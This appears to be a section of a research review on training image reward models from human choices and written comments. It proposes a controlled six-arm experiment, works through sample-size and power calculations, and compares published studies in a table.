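The descriptions also had two advantages that equal numbers of examples don't remove. First, a description gives the reward at a particular kind of moment, whereas a comparison shows only which of two clips has the higher total reward over as many as 50 steps, not which steps were responsible. Second, each description could summarise about 50 moments, because 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps were divided into 10,000 groups. A human comment on an image may identify the fault as precisely, but it rarely comes with an exact reward.

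Metz and colleagues imitated human error by adding random noise to the rewards used to generate the feedback. Descriptions were the most robust to this noise, but the researchers had to scale it separately for each kind of feedback, so the comparison depends partly on those scales. Real annotators also make systematic mistakes, such as favouring attractive faces or defending a choice they didn't make, and these don't average out as random noise does. The simulation also ignores annotation time, so one demonstration counts the same as one click. The researchers recommend fitting the simulated errors to measurements from people.

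Because the true reward was known, it was possible to measure how well the reward models correlated with it, which can't be done with human taste. This correlation poorly predicted how well the controllers performed. Some controllers for a humanoid robot came close to expert performance despite low correlations, while those for a four-legged robot did badly despite high correlations. An experiment on feedback should therefore also measure what happens when a generator trains against the reward model.

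### An experiment on generated images

To test written feedback on images directly, researchers could collect 50,000 prompts and use several generators to make one pair of images for each. They would then select 10,000 of these pairs at random as the core set.

For each of the 10,000 core pairs, an annotator clicks on the better image and then describes the strengths and faults of both, without naming the winner. Clicking first prevents the writing from changing the label, although some people may write to defend their choice. The annotators also click on the other 40,000 pairs without commenting. At 15 seconds per choice and 60 seconds per comment, the extra choices and the comments each take about 167 hours.

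| Arm | Choices | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 10,000 | None |
| Choices and human comments | 10,000 | 10,000, each with its own pair |
| Comments only | None | The same 10,000 |
| Extra choices | 50,000 | None |
| Shuffled comments | 10,000 | The same 10,000, moved to other pairs |
| Machine-written comments | 10,000 | 10,000 by a multimodal model |

The four arms with 10,000 choices all use the same choices. Annotators might choose more carefully when they know they must also write comments, so a separate group should judge a sample of the core pairs without writing any. If the two groups' choices differ in quality, the extra choices are also either less useful or more useful than the original ones.

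In every arm, the researchers then train a scalar reward model and a generative one from the same backbone. The scalar model learns from choices through the Bradley-Terry loss. It learns from comments through a second output layer, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment on edited images. The generative model gets an outcome reward based on the choices and a process reward based on the comments. One fixed language model compares the points in every arm that has comments.

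The comments-only arm needs preference labels to replace the clicks. A language model can infer from each comment which image the writer preferred, leaving out unclear cases. The model isn't shown the images, so its own assessment of them can't influence the labels.

The multimodal model that writes the machine comments gets the prompt and images but not the human choice, so it can't invent reasons to fit that choice. It writes about as much as people do.

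Comparing the first two arms, choices alone and choices with matched comments, measures what comments add on the same pairs. Part of any gain could come from extra practice at writing about images, regardless of what the comments say. The shuffled arm tests for this because it uses the same words and the same amount of training. But shuffled comments can also do harm, as they did in Yang and colleagues' experiment, so the gap between the matched and shuffled arms may overstate the benefit of matched comments. Comparing the shuffled arm with the choices-only arm shows how much of that gap comes from harm.

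The extra-choices arm shows whether writing comments was a good use of the annotators' time. If 10,000 comments improve accuracy by 2 points and 40,000 more choices improve it by 3, the comments contain useful information, but the annotators' time is better used making choices. Comparing the arm that has both choices and comments with the arm that has only comments shows what the choices add. In the cup and book example, the choices would add that wrong colours matter more than a bent handle.

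Comparing human-written with machine-written comments isolates what people contribute beyond what a strong model can supply. The gain from machine-written comments over choices alone measures the contribution of that model's knowledge. If both kinds of comment helped equally, even by a large amount, that would suggest developers could save annotators the time spent writing them.

Testing both scalar and generative reward models shows whether the benefit of comments depends on the type of model. Comments might help a generative model, which has to write critiques anyway, and do nothing for a scalar one. The effect of comments should be measured between two models of the same type, one trained with comments and one without, because generative models also use more computation when they score an image.

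### How many test pairs the experiment needs

A small test can miss a real difference or suggest one that doesn't exist. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If each reward model has its own test set, the number of pairs needed for each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²,

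where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies and *d* is the difference to detect. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For accuracies near 70% and a difference of 3 points, this gives 7.84 × 0.42 / 0.0009, or about 3,700 pairs per arm.

Testing both models on the same pairs is more efficient, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If exactly one model is right on a share *b* of the pairs, the number needed is

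*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*b* − *d*²) / *d*².

Suppose the first model alone is right on 9% of pairs and the second alone on 6%. Then *b* is 0.15, *d* is 0.03 and the test needs about 1,300 shared pairs. Of these, the first model alone should be right on about 117 and the second alone on about 78. If *b* were 0.30 and *d* were still 0.03, the test would need about 2,600 pairs.

A test of 170 pairs, the size used in *MM-RLHF*, has a standard error of 3.8 points at 50% accuracy. Even with shared pairs and a *b* of 0.15, it could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points. *MM-RLHF* drew several pairs from each question, and judgements on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the real uncertainty is larger. Using one pair per prompt avoids this problem.

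Three other things increase the number of pairs needed:

- **Wrong test labels.** If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true difference of 3 points shrinks to 2.4 on average, and the test needs over 50% more pairs. Several people should therefore judge each test pair.
- **Variation between training runs.** Two runs on the same data give different models. If their accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, a comparison of single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points from this source alone, and no number of test pairs reduces it. Five runs per arm bring it down to 0.6, and about 2,000 shared pairs then give 80% power.
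- **Several comparisons.** With five planned comparisons, researchers can limit the overall risk of a false alarm to 5% by allowing only 1% for each. Five runs per arm then need about 4,000 pairs.

The experiment above should therefore have about 4,000 carefully labelled test pairs and five runs of each of its 12 reward models. Testing whether comments help one type of model more than the other requires roughly twice as many test pairs to detect an effect of the same size, because it compares two differences.

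### What to measure besides pairwise accuracy

The 4,000 test pairs should come from generators that contributed no training images, ideally including some released after the researchers collected the feedback. A second set from familiar generators would show how far accuracy falls on unfamiliar ones. Testing on unfamiliar generators matters especially for comments, because "the handle doesn't meet the cup" describes a fault that any generator can make, whereas a model trained on choices might learn to recognise the style of the better generators.

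Accuracy is also an unreliable guide to how well a reward model selects outputs. Li and colleagues found that a higher rank on benchmarks of text answers about images didn't predict better results in best-of-N selection. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with RM-NLHF, adding the process reward raised average pairwise accuracy by about 2 points. But when the reward models chose the best of eight programs, 86.0% of RM-NLHF's choices passed a coding test, compared with 75.0% of the label-only model's. Programs taken without any selection passed 77.1% of the time, slightly more often than the label-only model's choices. On mathematics problems, the two reward models differed by only 1.6 points.

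The most important test is which reward model, when used to train a generator, leads to images that people prefer. The researchers should train the same generator with each reward model for the same number of steps and save images at several points, because reward hacking may appear only late in training. Judges should then compare the images without knowing which reward model was used. Detecting a win rate of 55% with 80% power takes about 780 independent comparisons, and detecting 60% takes about 190. Wu and colleagues made about 27 comparisons for each pair of versions, which is enough to detect only win rates of about 76% or more.

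For generative reward models, researchers should also check whether the critiques are sound. Comparing models by how often their correct verdicts come with unsound critiques can be misleading, because each model judges a different set of pairs correctly. A better model may get more hard pairs right, and its critiques of those pairs may be weaker. *EnGRICH* adds a measure that avoids this problem by comparing critiques only on pairs that every model judged correctly.

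Both *EnGRICH* and *RightDiff* (2026), another study of text answers, check critiques against the human explanations in HelpSteer3's validation set. For images, agreement with a human comment isn't enough, because annotators miss faults. People who didn't write any of the training comments should check each claim in a critique against the image and record which claims are true, which are false and which important faults are missing from the critique.

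### How the main studies compare

The table applies these criteria to the main comparisons from earlier sections. "Left to vary" includes only differences, other than the feedback itself, that could affect the result.

| Study and outputs judged | Held fixed | Left to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, rendered interfaces | Designers, time per method, backbone, training steps | Number of examples; a model's revisions for comments and sketches |
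| *MM-RLHF*, text answers about images and videos | Questions, answers, human rankings | Extra loss; GPT-4o's expansions; computation at test time |
| Zhang and colleagues, *BaseReward*, text answers about images | Backbone, 200,000 pairs | Type of model and loss; GPT-4o's text; computation at test time |
| Ye and colleagues, text answers | Pairs, labels, backbone, loss | A critic's help in both training and testing |
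| Yang and colleagues, *Joint Reward Modeling*, edited images | Images, labels, architecture, computation at test time | Extra loss and GPT-5's knowledge, with no human comments |
| Wang and colleagues, RM-NLHF, text answers | Pairs, labels, backbone, training settings | GPT-5 mini's help; training time; annotation time |
| *EnGRICH*, text answers, with 0 to 12,000 human critiques | 60,000 pairs and labels, backbone | Qwen3.7-Max's help, which grew with the number of critiques; annotation time |
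| Wang and colleagues, RationalRewards against plain distillation, generated and edited images | Teacher and student models | 80,000 human choices, which only RationalRewards used |
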